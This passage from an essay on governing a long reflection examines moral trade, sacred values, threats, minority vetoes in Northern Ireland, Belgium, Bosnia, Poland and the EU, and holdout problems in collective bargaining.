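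Strict religious communities may have an advantage as trading partners. Ord points out that a rigid rule against lying and breaking promises makes a person easier to trust. Most forms of consequentialism, by contrast, would require their adherents to break a deal if nobody could enforce it and breaking it wouldn't harm their reputation.

### Values that people refuse to sell

These examples assume that everyone is willing to bargain. The traditionalists might not be, and offering them more could make matters worse.

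*The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000) defines a sacred value as one that a moral community treats as infinitely important, so that its members may not weigh it against ordinary goods. Someone who names a price for a friendship or a child has failed as a friend or a parent. In two of the paper's five studies, people responded to proposals to put a price on such values with moral outrage and with "moral cleansing", or acts that reaffirm the threatened value. But Tetlock and colleagues note that people's choices may contradict their claims to give a value infinite weight.

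Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007), in *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, tested the idea on people involved in a real dispute. They surveyed 601 Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom identified with Hamas or Islamic Jihad. All the participants opposed the compromises in question. Moral absolutists, who rejected any trade-off over the issue however much their people would gain, made up 46% of the settlers, 54% of the students and around 80% of the refugees.

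The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three versions of a hypothetical peace deal. In one experiment with settlers, the basic version had Israel give up 99% of the West Bank and accept a Palestinian state. In the second version, the United States would also pay Israel $1 billion a year for a hundred years. The third left out the money but had the Palestinians give up their claim to a right of return, which was sacred to them. This concession had little practical value, because Israel would not have taken in any refugees under the basic deal either.

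The extra benefit made participants who were not absolutists less hostile to the deal, as an economist would expect, but it made absolutists angrier and more supportive of violent opposition. Disgust at cash can't fully explain this reaction, because in two of the six experiments the benefit was a life of peace and prosperity rather than money. Symbolic concessions had the opposite effect on absolutists. They roughly halved the odds of intense anger and disgust among the students, and cut the odds of intense support for violence among the settlers by three quarters. They didn't make people noticeably more confident that the deal would work, so the gesture itself probably reduced the hostility.

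The deals were hypothetical, though, and people might respond differently to a real offer. The researchers also used one-tailed tests, which make it easier to find an effect in the expected direction. Even with these tests, the overall fall in settlers' support for violence narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

Later work both supports and qualifies the finding. Scientific American's *The Psychology of the Taboo Trade-Off* describes a study of Iran's nuclear programme in which people who held the programme sacred reacted worse to a deal that included $40 billion for Iran. The article says this result matches the earlier ones and a study in Indonesia. But Tetlock (2003), in *Thinking the unthinkable*, reports that people often accept a forbidden trade-off when someone presents it as routine, or as a tragic choice between two sacred values. *Sacred versus Pseudo-Sacred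 Values* (2017) adds that most research on deference to sacred values involves low stakes, and argues that deference must fall as the stakes rise, because nobody can make an unlimited commitment to every sacred cause.

Cavatorta, Groom and Sher (2025), in *Revealing the zone of possible agreement between parties in conflict*, are more hopeful about bargaining. In 2022 they asked 1,197 Palestinians and 679 Israelis to rank possible peace deals alongside the status quo. Each deal changed or kept the existing arrangement on each of eight issues, which allowed 256 combinations. The researchers estimated that 55 of these were better than the status quo for both populations on average. The deal with the greatest joint gains combined freedom of movement, open access to holy sites, prisoner releases and Palestinian recognition of Israel as the nation-state of the Jewish people. The researchers also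 cite work in Cyprus in which monetary compensation raised support for a settlement among both Greek and Turkish Cypriots.

These results don't contradict those of Ginges and colleagues, because averages don't show whether some people would refuse any deal. A quarter of the Israelis preferred the status quo to every deal they saw. All 55 of the promising deals also included the recognition of Israel, which has great symbolic importance. The survey took place before the Hamas attack of October 2023 and the war that followed, which may have changed people's preferences.

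A majority that wants the traditionalists to accept enhancement should therefore be careful about offering them money. Mildly opposed people may take it, but committed traditionalists may conclude that the majority thinks their children are for sale. A symbolic concession might work better, such as a formal acknowledgment that parents who refuse enhancement are not abusing their children. This carries some risk, because a gesture can make people less angry about losing without reducing what they lose, and the majority could use apologies to avoid compensating them fully.

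### Threats

A party can also profit from other people's convictions by threatening to violate them. Suppose Bob cares greatly about the mistreatment of animals and Alice doesn't. Alice can commit to mistreating many animals unless Bob gives her resources. Whether Bob complies or refuses, he will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never existed. In an ordinary trade, he could refuse and be no worse off.

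Paying people to stop doing wrong may encourage threats of this sort. Ord mentions a man who might start eating meat in the hope of being paid to stop. He thinks such incentives could reduce the value of moral trade but would hardly make it harmful overall, since people would stop making offers they believed did more harm than good. This is less reassuring once someone has made a binding threat, because they will then carry it out if nobody pays.

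Moorhouse and MacAskill show that threats could do great damage even if only a few are carried out. Suppose people spend 1% of all resources on carrying out threats, in whatever way the victims find worst. If bad things matter as much as good ones, the future is worth 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98 of what it could have been. If bad things matter a hundred times as much, it is worth 0.99 − 1 = −0.01, which is worse than nothing. Even threats that nobody carries out could ruin people. Those with the right moral view may be less willing to make threats, and could lose most of their resources by paying others not to do terrible things.

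Threats like Alice's could be hard to outlaw, even though most countries already outlaw blackmail. Blackmail laws usually concern harm to the victim, whereas Alice is threatening to harm animals. If the law allows her to treat animals that way, it is hard to say what crime she has committed. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that no existing legal system draws the line so as to exclude threats like hers, which suggests that it may be very difficult to draw objectively. A court would need to know, for example, what Alice would have done if Bob had not cared. A farmer who already keeps animals in bad conditions and asks for money to improve them is offering a trade. Someone who builds the same farm in order to be paid to close it is making a threat, but would also say they were just running a farm.

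Dissenting communities are easy to threaten because their beliefs give outsiders many inexpensive ways to distress them. For example, anyone with a printer could threaten to print a million pictures that a religious community considers blasphemous. Carrying out threats may also make later agreement harder. Cavatorta and colleagues found that Israelis who had suffered violence in the conflict, or knew someone who had, would accept fewer than a third as many deals as other Israelis, though the two groups also differed in other ways.

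### What a small community has to sell

The traditionalists can offer their votes on questions that matter less to them. Ord describes a small party that holds the balance of power and supports several government bills in return for the one policy it cares about most. With 200 million votes, the traditionalists could do the same in any close contest over taxes, asking in return for an exemption for their children. Forty monks would almost never have enough votes to make such a trade.

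A share of the stars would be far more valuable to both communities. The Milky Way contains at least 100 billion stars, so an equal division among ten billion people would give each person ten. The monks, who need only one valley, would own 400. Communities with modest wants could become very rich this way, and could exchange claims they have no use for with others who agree to leave them in peace. They should probably do this early. Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that once people with modest wants are very rich, they may want ever more of whatever is left, which makes them much harder to satisfy. None of this is possible if the majority can vote itself all the stars, since it then has no need to buy them.

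In the earlier example, even rich traditionalists could buy an exemption for their own children but could not stop enhancement altogether. Out of every hundred people, the 83 supporters valued the verdict at 8,300 in total, while the two traditionalists could raise only 500 each, or 1,000 together. But if the supporters value each enhanced newborn equally, and 2% of newborns are traditionalist, exempting those children would cost the supporters only 166, which the traditionalists could easily pay.

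The majority might refuse any offer, because it has sacred values too. People who believe every child has a right to enhancement may see an offer of galaxies for permission to withhold it as a bribe to ignore child abuse. The traditionalists might have more success if they conceded something they hold sacred themselves, such as by promising not to shun any of their children who choose enhancement as adults.

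## Vetoes held by named communities

If the majority refuses every offer, the traditionalists have only their votes, and 2% of the votes can't stop a verdict under any ordinary threshold. A group veto lets a named community stop or delay a decision by itself, whether it has 200 million members or forty.

The political scientist Arend Lijphart made the best-known case for such vetoes in the 1970s. He proposed that rival communities should govern together in countries split by religion, language or ethnicity. In his model, the main groups share the cabinet, run their own affairs as far as possible, and receive public jobs and money in rough proportion to their size. Each can also veto decisions that threaten its vital interests. Haymond (2020) explains in *Minority Vetoes in Consociational Legislatures* that a minority needs the veto because the other groups in a shared government can still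 outvote it.

Lijphart expected groups to use their vetoes sparingly, because having a veto makes a group feel safer, each group fears that its rivals will retaliate in kind, and leaders want to avoid deadlock. Critics reply that a group that never accepted power-sharing can use its veto to wreck the government. The record is mixed. Wolff and Cordell, in *Power sharing*, find long periods of democratic stability in Switzerland, Austria, the Netherlands and Belgium, but not in Lebanon, Cyprus, Fiji or Malaysia. These countries differ in so many other ways that the comparison is weak evidence about vetoes.

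### Subjects and effects

Lijphart gave little guidance on the details. A constitution can list the subjects a veto covers or let each group decide what is vital to it. Kosovo's constitution lists eight subjects, including language, education and religious freedom. A law on any of them needs a majority of the deputies in seats reserved for minorities as well as a majority of all deputies. This veto applies without anyone having to invoke it.

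A list of the subjects a community can veto limits abuse, but it can leave out something that later becomes vital. People drawing one up before a long reflection would probably think of schools and worship, but perhaps not of redesigning newborns' minds. A list also doesn't stop a group from using its veto as leverage in another dispute. *Petitions of Concern* (Schwartz 2014) describes how this happened in Cyprus. By 1961 Turkish Cypriots believed the government was too slow to fill the public jobs reserved for them, so their members of parliament vetoed new tax laws. The president, a Greek Cypriot, went on applying the old laws, and the power-sharing system later collapsed in renewed violence.

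Vetoes also differ in their effect. Some delay a proposal and require further talks, some raise the level of support it needs, and some defeat it outright. Haymond knew of no power-sharing legislature with a veto of the last kind. But if a proposal needs a majority within the objecting group, the group can still defeat it by voting no.

### Northern Ireland's petition of concern

Northern Ireland's veto dates from the 1998 agreement between unionists, who want to remain in the United Kingdom, and nationalists, who want a united Ireland. Members of its Assembly register as Unionist, Nationalist or Other. If thirty members sign a petition of concern about a proposal, a simple majority is no longer enough to pass it. It then needs either a majority overall and in both the unionist and nationalist blocs, or 60% overall and at least 40% of each bloc.

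Suppose the Assembly has 35 unionists, 35 nationalists and 20 Others. Every nationalist, every Other and five unionists support a bill, 60 of the 90 members in all. If the remaining 30 unionists sign a petition, the bill fails because only 14% of unionists support it. The 20 Others can't block a bill this way, because even if ten more members sign their petition, the bill passes as long as most unionists and most nationalists vote for it. Haymond classifies the petition as open to any group because any thirty members can sign, but Schwartz points out that it gives only the two main blocs a veto.

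Members used the petition seven times between 1999 and 2002, and 49 times between 2007 and March 2013. Professor Jonathan Tonge put the figure for 2011 to 2016 at 115, 86 of them from unionist parties, in evidence that appears in Parallel Parliament's *Northern Ireland (Ministers, Elections and Petitions of Concern) Bill (First sitting) Debate* (2021). These totals exaggerate the obstruction somewhat, because members often file several petitions against different clauses of one bill. Schwartz found that 24 petitions about legislation up to March 2013 concerned only eight bills. The Assembly had also passed 86 laws since 2007, only 15 fewer than the Scottish Parliament, which has wider powers and no such veto.

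Schwartz told the news site The Detail, in *Stormont's petition of concern used 115 times in five years*, that what the veto was used for was a bigger problem than how often it was used. He thinks it exists for matters on which unionists and nationalists predictably differ as communities, such as flags, languages and the legacy of the conflict. Most early petitions concerned such matters. But the Democratic Unionist Party (DUP), which for a time had enough members to petition alone, also used the veto against same-sex marriage. In November 2015 a narrow majority of the Assembly voted for same-sex marriage, but a petition blocked it.

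A veto meant for one kind of minority had thus blocked a right wanted by another, gay and lesbian people, who had no veto of their own. The veto stopped them from marrying, whereas the change would have left religious conservatives' own marriages as they were, though conservatives might reply that marriage mattered more to them than any flag. The UK parliament eventually legislated for same-sex marriage in 2019, but a long reflection would have no higher parliament to step in.

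The DUP's opponents also used petitions in moral disputes. In 2013 Sinn Féin, the Alliance Party and the Green Party blocked an amendment that would have tightened abortion law, although most unionists and a nationalist party supported it. Schwartz considers this an abuse too, regardless of whether the result was good.

In a 2020 deal called New Decade, New Approach, the parties promised to use petitions only in the most exceptional circumstances and as a last resort, according to the UK government's *First Report on the Use of the Petition of Concern Mechanism*. A 2022 Act put the deal's reforms into law. A petition now needs signatures from at least two parties and starts a 14-day period in which members can consider it before any vote.

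The two-party rule stops one party from acting alone, but allied parties can satisfy it easily. In June 2026 a proposal to raise the age of criminal responsibility from 10 to 14, with an exception for the most serious crimes, failed after a DUP petition. Head Topics' *Unionist Veto Blocks Plan to Raise Minimum Age of Criminal Responsibility* reports that four members of the Ulster Unionist Party signed the petition, which made it valid. The age of criminal responsibility does not seem to be a distinctively unionist issue.

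That November the same two parties petitioned against a bill that would have required a plan to recruit and train staff for Irish-language schools. Slugger O'Toole's *Weekly Bulletin 14/11/26* (2026) reports that the bill's sponsor called the petition an abuse of a device for protecting minorities. The Ulster Unionist leader said the bill would duplicate existing work and cost too much, while the DUP's leader linked the petition to a quarrel over a parade. The bill fell in the Assembly vote, according to Tuairisc.ie's *Bille Gaelscolaíochta Shinn Féin caite i dtraipisí i ndiaidh vóta i Stormont*. Restricting petitions to matters of identity would not have saved the bill, because language is one of the subjects Schwartz thinks they should cover.

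Four of Northern Ireland's five main parties had proposed changes to the power-sharing system by July 2026. Unionists may have particular reason to keep the veto, though. The columnist Emerson (2026), in *Unionists have begun to think of themselves as a minority*, describes a change of outlook that makes a veto more valuable to them, because a group that expects to lose its majority stands to benefit from protections for minorities.

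### Belgium's alarm bell and Bosnia's vital interests

Belgium's alarm-bell procedure lets a language group in the federal parliament delay a bill but not block it. Members belong to a Dutch or a French group. If three quarters of a group sign a motion explaining how a bill could gravely damage relations between the communities, parliament suspends the bill. The cabinet, where the two communities have equal representation and decide by consensus, has 30 days to recommend a solution. Parliament then votes again, and the group can't use the procedure a second time on the same bill.

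Language groups had used the procedure only twice when Haymond wrote. He attributes this to the high threshold, the duty to give reasons, and Belgium's communities already running their own schools and cultural policy, which leaves less to fight about in the federal parliament. As with Swiss referendums, the low number may not reflect proposals that politicians dropped in advance.

Wasaweb's *Belgium Alarm bell sounded* (2010) describes one of the two occasions when the bell was rung. Flemish parties wanted to split a disputed constituency, and French-speaking parties rang the bell to stop them. The government had already fallen, so no functioning cabinet could broker a deal. On the same day, members voted for a ban on wearing the burka and niqab in public. Muslim women had no power to suspend this bill about their religious dress the way French speakers could suspend the one about the constituency.

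Belgium does have an alarm bell procedure for ideological and philosophical minorities, whose rights are guaranteed by Article 11 of the constitution (Constitute Project, *Belgium 1831 (rev. 2025)*). It operates in the parliaments of the language communities. If enough members claim that a proposal discriminates on ideological or philosophical grounds, they can suspend it and refer the dispute to the federal parliament, where the local majority may lack a majority. This is a better model for a dissenting community because the rule doesn't name the beneficiaries, so Catholics could use it in one parliament and secular humanists in another. But a group still needs enough sympathetic members of parliament to use the procedure, and a community as small as forty monks would have none.

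Bosnia and Herzegovina's constitution, part of the agreement that ended its war in 1995, names three "constituent peoples": Bosniaks, Croats and Serbs. Each has five delegates in the upper house, the House of Peoples. A majority of any people's delegates can declare that a proposal would destroy a vital national interest, and the proposal then needs a majority of each people's delegates to pass. If a majority of another people's delegates object to the declaration, a commission with one delegate from each people has five days to settle the dispute. If it fails, the case goes to the Constitutional Court.

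The constitution requires the court to review such cases for "procedural regularity", but in practice the court has also decided whether a vital interest was at stake. The Constitutional Court of Bosnia and Herzegovina's *Unblocking the Parliamentary Assembly* calls this an atypical task for a constitutional court because it brings judges so close to lawmaking.

In 2013 parents in Bosnia and Herzegovina couldn't obtain identity numbers for newborn children, because the old law on the numbers was no longer in force. Bosniak delegates vetoed the replacement law. According to the BiH Dayton Project, they argued that the urgent procedure used to adopt it threatened their people's vital interests, and the long delay in passing a new law led to mass protests in Sarajevo. In September the Constitutional Court found the veto irregular, because choosing to hurry a bill wasn't a decision that delegates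 could veto. The court corrected the misuse only after families had gone without the numbers.

This veto is rarely used. Schwartz suggests that court review may discourage its use, while Haymond's explanation is that politicians prefer another veto. Two thirds of the representatives from either of Bosnia's two self-governing regions can block a law without claiming that a vital interest is at stake. Both explanations may be right, in which case reviewing one veto carefully does little good while an easier one is available.

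A reviewing court also needs the minority's trust. Bosniaks in Republika Srpska, the mainly Serb region, have a similar veto over regional laws, and the region's constitutional court reviews its use. N1's *RS Constitutional Court rules no violation of Bosniak vital national interest* (2025) reports that in October 2025 the court rejected Bosniak objections to a law on referendums. The ruling may have been correct, but Bosniaks had to accept it from a court in the same region whose assembly had passed the law.

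### Naming the holders

People in Bosnia who don't belong to one of the three constituent peoples have no such veto. In *Sejdić and Finci v. Bosnia and Herzegovina* (2009), the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Bosnia had discriminated against a Roma man and a Jewish man by barring them from standing for the House of Peoples or the presidency. Avaz's *Komšić urges Constitutional Court that provisions on vital interest be declared unconstitutional* reports that Željko Komšić, a member of the presidency, later challenged the rules that reserve regional vetoes for the constituent peoples.

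The political scientists John McGarry and Brendan O'Leary distinguish two ways to choose which groups share power. Corporate power-sharing names them in advance, usually by ethnicity, religion or language. Liberal power-sharing, which they prefer, gives power to whatever groups win enough support in elections. Haymond notes that naming groups can reassure people who have just fought a war and wouldn't trust a vague promise. The liberal method lets groups form and dissolve, and doesn't shut out people the drafters forgot.

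A fixed list of communities of belief would soon go out of date. A European list from the year 1500 would have omitted the Quakers and the Mormons. The traditionalists in the enhancement example might not exist as a community until someone proposed enhancing newborns, centuries after the reflection began. Religious communities also split and merge, and people convert. If the traditionalists divided over whether to allow a treatment that only prevented disease, both halves might claim the original veto.

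Letting groups declare themselves creates the opposite problem of too many vetoes. If any million people could register as a community, ten billion people could form 10,000 communities with a veto each. The forty monks still wouldn't qualify, and lowering the minimum to forty would allow 250 million vetoes. Everyone without a veto would have a reason to register, although a community that already had one would gain little from a second.

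Open membership would also let opponents take over a community. Slightly more than 200 million people, about 2.4% of the 83% who support enhancement, could register as traditionalists and outvote the real ones on whether to use the veto. The community would therefore need some control over who joins, which would give power to whoever keeps the register.

Some constitutions give all minorities a joint veto instead of one each. This limits the number of vetoes but favours the largest minority. In Kosovo, Serbs hold ten of the twenty reserved seats and the Gorani, a small Muslim community, hold one. If everyone votes, the ten Serbs can block a law that needs a majority of those twenty, while the Gorani deputy needs nine allies to do so. In a joint veto for everyone opposed to enhancement, the 15% who object only mildly would outnumber the traditionalists by more than seven to one, and could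 trade the veto for something they wanted more.

### A veto for the traditionalists

The traditionalists' best claim is to a veto over what happens to their own newborns. A veto over the whole verdict would also affect everyone else's children, and would put the traditionalists in the position the DUP took on same-sex marriage. The narrower veto is close to an exemption. It is harder to design when a verdict spends common resources or changes everyone's surroundings, because no part of the decision applies only to them.

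A delay would protect these communities less than a veto would. Thirty more days of talks would hardly matter after centuries of argument. A twenty-year delay or a series of repeated votes would protect only the children born in the meantime, unless the majority changed its mind or the two sides agreed to leave the choice until adulthood.

Someone would also have to check that the traditionalists were not using the veto to extract concessions on taxes or land. Most judges would probably belong to the 83%, so they should check only whether altering newborns' minds violates a central belief of the community, not whether that belief is correct. A panel with equal numbers from each side would be fairer, but it might deadlock. The outcome would then depend on whether the veto stood or lapsed by default.

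It is also unclear who could invoke the veto on behalf of 200 million people. Forty monks can meet in one room, but the traditionalists would need elders, an elected council or a vote of all members. Suppose 70% of the traditionalists want to use the veto and 30% would quietly accept enhancement for their children. A Belgian threshold of three quarters would leave the 140 million who object without protection, while a simple majority would impose the refusal on 60 million who don't share it. Elders could decide more quickly, but they might refuse enhancement mainly to protect their own authority.

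## Holdouts and obstruction

A community's leaders might also refuse a verdict because other people need their consent. If the verdict can't go ahead without it, the leaders may be able to get far more in exchange for consenting than the community would lose under the verdict. Economists call a party that withholds needed consent to get better terms a holdout.

### The price of the last consent

Suppose the majority would gain 100 from a verdict and ten communities would lose 2 each. The majority could compensate them all with 20 and keep 80. But if each community has a veto, and nine agree to accept 2 each once the verdict goes ahead, the majority still stands to gain 82. It would rather pay the tenth community anything up to that than give up the verdict, so that community can demand as much as 82, which is 41 times its loss.

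All ten communities can work this out, so none of them wants to settle early. If each asks for 12, far less than 82, the demands total 120 and the deal fails, although everyone could have gained from it. If nine consents were enough, the majority could leave out whichever community asked for the most, so the communities would have to compete by asking for less. But the community left out would lose 2 and get nothing, so dropping the unanimity requirement to prevent holdouts also removes each community's protection.

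The haggling is harder to settle because what a party stands to lose is usually known only to that party. *Land Assembly without Eminent Domain* (Winn, McCarter and DeSantis, 2018) describes a hypothetical developer who needs twenty adjoining plots for a hotel. Nineteen owners accept her offer, but the last, who grew up in his house, refuses. She can't tell whether he loves the house or wants more money.

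The holdout problem gets worse as groups grow. Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, considered a yes-or-no decision that needs everyone's agreement, where each person's gain or loss is known only to them and is independent of everyone else's. They proved that, under mild conditions, the chance that the group adopts a worthwhile proposal falls towards zero as the group grows. This can happen even when everybody knows the proposal is worthwhile.

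Suppose a public project costs 1 per person, and each person has an even chance of valuing it at 3 or at nothing. The average value is 1.5, so in a large group the project is almost certainly worth having. People who value it at nothing won't agree to pay, so the others would have to pay about 2 each. But those who do value it can pretend they don't. Their only reason not to is the chance that their own pretence will stop the project, which in a group of 10,000 is at most 0.8%. So nobody will pay more than 0.8% of 3, or about 0.024. However the organisers arrange the payments, their chance of funding the project is at most 37% with ten people, 12% with a hundred and 1.2% with ten thousand.

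Lehrer and Neeman (2000), in *The Scope of Anonymous Voluntary Bargaining Under Asymmetric Information*, extend the result to groups in which people's preferences resemble their neighbours'. They add that people who would lose from a change exaggerate their losses to collect more compensation. In a large group, either almost nothing changes or somebody has to be coerced. Their proof covers only procedures that ignore participants' identities. They accept that tailored procedures might do better, but think these would be too complicated for large groups. They give the example of oil fields, which yield more when their owners run them as a single unit. Nearly everyone in the industry agreed on this, yet in 1975, more than a century after the first American discovery, as many as 60% of the fields in Oklahoma and 80% of those in Texas were still not fully under joint operation.

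A long reflection that needed the consent of ten billion individuals would therefore probably never act. Asking a few dozen communities would be more promising, though each would have more power to hold out. Holdouts are also a problem for the equal division of the galaxies, which looked attractive as a starting point for trade. Goldstein and Salib object in *Liberalism Forever* that very fragmented ownership makes resources expensive to use and encourages holdouts, and they prefer clear property rights in medium-sized bundles. If a project needed every star in some region, forty monks who owned one of them could demand a very high price for it.

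### What people do with a veto

The theory assumes that people with a veto will exploit it, but they might instead feel more pressure to accept, since their single vote could ruin the agreement. In *Decision costs in legislative bargaining*, Miller and Vanberg (2013) tested this on 48 Oxford students, who divided £20 in groups of three. Whenever a proposal failed, the money shrank by a tenth before the next attempt. Half the students needed two of three votes to pass a proposal, and the other half needed all three.

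In the first round, 87% of proposals passed under majority rule and 70% under unanimity. Some of that gap arises because three votes are harder to get than two, but individuals also rejected more of the offers of about 30%, turning down 64% of them under unanimity and 48% under majority rule. The rule made no difference for more generous offers. Miller and Vanberg suggest that a person who refuses risks being left out of the next deal under majority rule, but not under unanimity.

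The refusals did little for those who made them. In the 22 cases where somebody's refusal counted, the average offer rose from 28% to 32% in the next round. But the sum had shrunk from £20 to £18, so the offer rose only from about £5.60 to £5.76, and the group lost £2 with each failed proposal. The veto did protect people, though. In the last ten of the fifteen periods, more than three quarters of proposals under majority rule gave one member nothing, whereas almost every proposal under unanimity gave all three at least 30%.

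Buchanan and Tullock expected the disadvantage of unanimity to grow with the size of the group. Miller and Vanberg (2014), in *Group size and decision rules in legislative bargaining*, found no sign of this, though their larger groups had only seven members. *Legislative Bargaining Experiments* (2020), a survey of the field, reports that groups under unanimity agreed much faster when members could talk beforehand, mostly because they talked openly about fairness. When talking was costly, however, groups under unanimity talked for longer and failed to agree more often, especially if some members had less to lose from failure. A long reflection would usually include such members, because a community that likes the default loses nothing when talks fail.

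In these experiments everyone had a veto or nobody did. A named community with a veto is more like the special member in *Veto power in committees*, an experiment by Kagel, Sung and Winter in which one person out of three could block any proposal. After each failure the money shrank by 5% in some committees and by 50% in others. In theory every committee should have agreed at once. According to the survey, committees with a veto player took longer, especially when the money shrank by only 5%, and the veto player took a larger share when making the proposals. Sung (2007), in *Dissertation abstract*, adds that the other members were much readier to compromise than the veto player, and suggests limiting veto players' right to make proposals. By that advice, the traditionalists could reject a plan for newborns but would not draft it. The finding about delay is less encouraging, since a reflection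 with ten thousand years to spare would be under very little pressure to agree quickly.

Delay can also be useful. *Bargaining in the Shadow of Uncertainty* (2022) studies groups that may benefit from waiting. In theory, majority rule can lead such groups to waste opportunities, while unanimity never does, and a laboratory experiment broadly supported this prediction. Members of a winning majority may settle too soon because they fear being left out of a later one. This matters for a long reflection, whose purpose is to wait for better information.

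In the land-buying experiments that the Mercatus Center, a research institute, reviewed, the parties failed to assemble the land in an average of 9.8% of cases, but the rate ranged from 0 to 59.4%. *An Experimental Study of the Holdout Problem in a Multilateral Bargaining Game* (Cadigan, Schmitt and colleagues, 2009) found that people began more aggressively when they had several periods to bargain, but that nearly all the exchanges eventually took place. *The Holdout Problem and Urban Sprawl* (Swope, Schmitt and colleagues, 2009) found that a buyer earned less when there were more sellers. *Contracts, Behavior, and the Land-assembly Problem* (Swope, Wielgus and colleagues, 2011) cast doubt on the idea that it pays to be the last seller, though it studied only two sellers at a time.

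The buyer may be the one holding out. *Who's Holding Out?* (Winn and McCarter 2017) reports experiments in which people lost 18.8% of the possible gains to delay and failed deals, much of it because buyers made low offers. Similarly, a majority might offer the traditionalists almost nothing and then accuse them of obstruction.

Competition works well against holdouts where it is available. Isaac, Kitchens and Portillo (2016) found that letting sites compete for a development more than doubled the rate at which buyers assembled land. A majority that wants galaxies can likewise turn to other galaxies if one community holds out, but a majority that wants to enhance every newborn has no alternative, because there is only one human species.

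### Poland's parliament and the European Union

The Sejm, the parliament of the Polish-Lithuanian Commonwealth, represented the nobility and had long worked by consensus. In 1652 the deputy Władysław Siciński refused to let a session run past its deadline, and the other deputies accepted that his objection had ended it. The acts of a session passed or failed together, so a deputy could now void everything the Sejm had agreed by objecting to a single item. This power became known as the liberum veto. During the reign of Augustus III, from 1733 to 1763, only one session passed any laws.

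Deputies who broke up the Sejm often did so on behalf of great landowners or foreign courts. When a law needs every deputy's consent, it has to satisfy the most demanding one, and an opponent can block it by bribing whichever deputy will accept the least money. The nobles could get around the veto by forming a confederation, a temporary league whose Sejm decided by majority.

Historians disagree about how far the veto caused the partitions of Poland, in which Russia, Prussia and Austria divided up the whole country between 1772 and 1795. In the late nineteenth century, Michał Bobrzyński and other historians in Kraków blamed Poland's own weak government. Tadeusz Korzon and others in Warsaw stressed that the neighbours had destroyed a state that was already recovering. The order of events partly supports both views. The constitution of 1791 abolished the veto, and the state disappeared four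 years later, so the veto can't have been the only cause. But Russia had earlier insisted on preserving it, presumably because it kept Poland weak. The veto also protected noblemen rather than the serfs who worked their land.

The European Union still needs unanimity for most foreign policy decisions and for admitting new members, so a candidate that satisfies one objecting member can still face a veto from another. Greece held up Macedonia's accession for years because it objected to the country's name. After the country became North Macedonia in 2019, France blocked talks because it wanted to reform the accession process, and in 2020 Bulgaria blocked them in a dispute over history and language.

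Hungary's vetoes look more like bargaining. In December 2023 its prime minister, Viktor Orbán, left the room so that the other 26 leaders could agree to open accession talks with Ukraine. At the same summit he blocked €50 billion of aid to Ukraine, but he agreed to it seven weeks later. The day before the summit, the European Commission had released about €10 billion that it had been withholding from Hungary over concerns about the independence of its courts. The Commission said Hungary had met the conditions, while critics thought the Commission was paying for Orbán's consent.

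The other governments have since got around such vetoes. In December 2025 they used an emergency economic power, which doesn't require unanimity, to keep Russian central bank assets frozen, so no single government could release them by refusing to renew sanctions. That month they also agreed to lend Ukraine €90 billion over 2026 and 2027, and exempted Hungary, Slovakia and the Czech Republic from the cost. An exemption like this meets the objection of a government that doesn't want to pay, but not of one that thinks the loan itself is a mistake.

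### A reflection that nobody can end

People choosing the voting rules for a long reflection would probably make them demanding, for the reasons Buchanan and Tullock gave. In *An experimental investigation of the calculus of consent*, Hoffer and Niederjohn (2025) let groups pick their own voting rule. The groups tended towards less demanding rules when agreement was costly and bad decisions did little harm. In a long reflection, agreement would be less costly and bad decisions could do great harm.

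Like Stocker, the economist Robin Hanson argued in 2021 that preventing irreversible change for centuries would take a very intrusive authority, in effect a world government. People living under it would get used to a static society and come to see it as proper, even ideal. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, any small group could veto the decision to end it, and the arrangement might go on forever.

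A group could want the reflection never to end without being greedy. In the earlier invented ratings, the traditionalists preferred the present to both the verdict and an exemption, so they would sincerely want this. So would any community that was content with the default and expected to lose once the reflection ended.

One stubborn group might relent within a few centuries, but if several groups each hold a veto, the deadlock could last much longer. Suppose ten communities must all agree to end the reflection, and in any century each independently has a 50% chance of being willing. They will all be willing about once in a thousand centuries. With twenty communities, the average wait is about 100 million years, a hundred times longer than MacAskill's million-year version of the reflection. If people also grow attached to the static society, as Hanson expects, the chance of agreement will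 fall over time.

A defender of the veto can reply that waiting keeps options open. If the traditionalists refuse, a later generation can still enhance its children, whereas nobody could undo the enhancement of a whole generation. This is a good reply to complaints about one or a few refusals. But people who would have benefited live and die in the meantime, and distant galaxies move permanently out of reach as the universe expands. The period also has to be almost perfectly safe. If the risk of catastrophe is 1 in 100,000 each year, the chance of one within 100,000 years is 63%. And if nobody can end the reflection in practice, it has itself become a lock-in.

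Paying the people who lose from a change would help to some extent. *Policy Experimentation in Committees* models a committee that chooses in each period between a safe option and a risky reform. Even small transfers between members let the committee try reforms as often as is best, unless some members have a veto. In that case the transfers have to be large enough, which is a problem if a member with a veto regards payment as an insult.

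If the default were reversed, so that the reflection ended unless a strong consensus renewed it, a small group could end it by refusing to renew it. It seems better to require separate consent for each irreversible act than to make a single decision about ending the reflection. A community that blocked changes to the human genome would then not also keep everyone out of the next galaxy. Ord's version already leans toward this, since it asks for confidence before each bold step. Hanson's argument is strongest against versions that hold everything back until one final agreement.

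### Telling protection from obstruction

Outsiders can't observe a community's motives, but they can often check whether the verdict itself would harm the community. The traditionalists' objection to enhancing their own newborns easily passes this test. The Turkish Cypriot veto on tax laws fails it, because the underlying dispute was about public jobs. The test is less decisive when people care about how others live, as the traditionalists do.

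Another test is whether something narrower than a veto would remove the harm. Religious conservatives in Northern Ireland could have kept their own marriages as they were without blocking everyone else's. A community that turns down an exemption that would fully protect its own way of life is using the veto either to win concessions or to govern other people. But some verdicts, such as a decision to change the night sky, would affect every community and so do not allow exemptions.

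A community's response to an offer of money is harder to interpret. A community can honestly accept compensation for a real loss, even though dropping an objection in exchange for money looks like holding out. In the example with ten communities, a demand for 2 or 3 is compensation, but a demand for 82 is not. Refusing money doesn't prove sincerity, because holdouts also reject early offers. What a community asks for may reveal more than whether it will bargain. Traditionalists who want their own schools and doctors are asking for something related to their loss, unlike traditionalists who want lower taxes.

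A community could pass all these tests and still do enormous damage. Suppose the forty monks sincerely believe that the stars are holy and that nobody should touch them. The verdict harms them by their own standards, exempting them would not help, and they won't take money. If passing the tests were enough for a veto, forty people could stop ten billion from ever reaching the stars. Sincerity is a strong reason to give people control over their own lives, but any veto over what everyone else does must also depend on how much everyone else would lose.

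### Remedies

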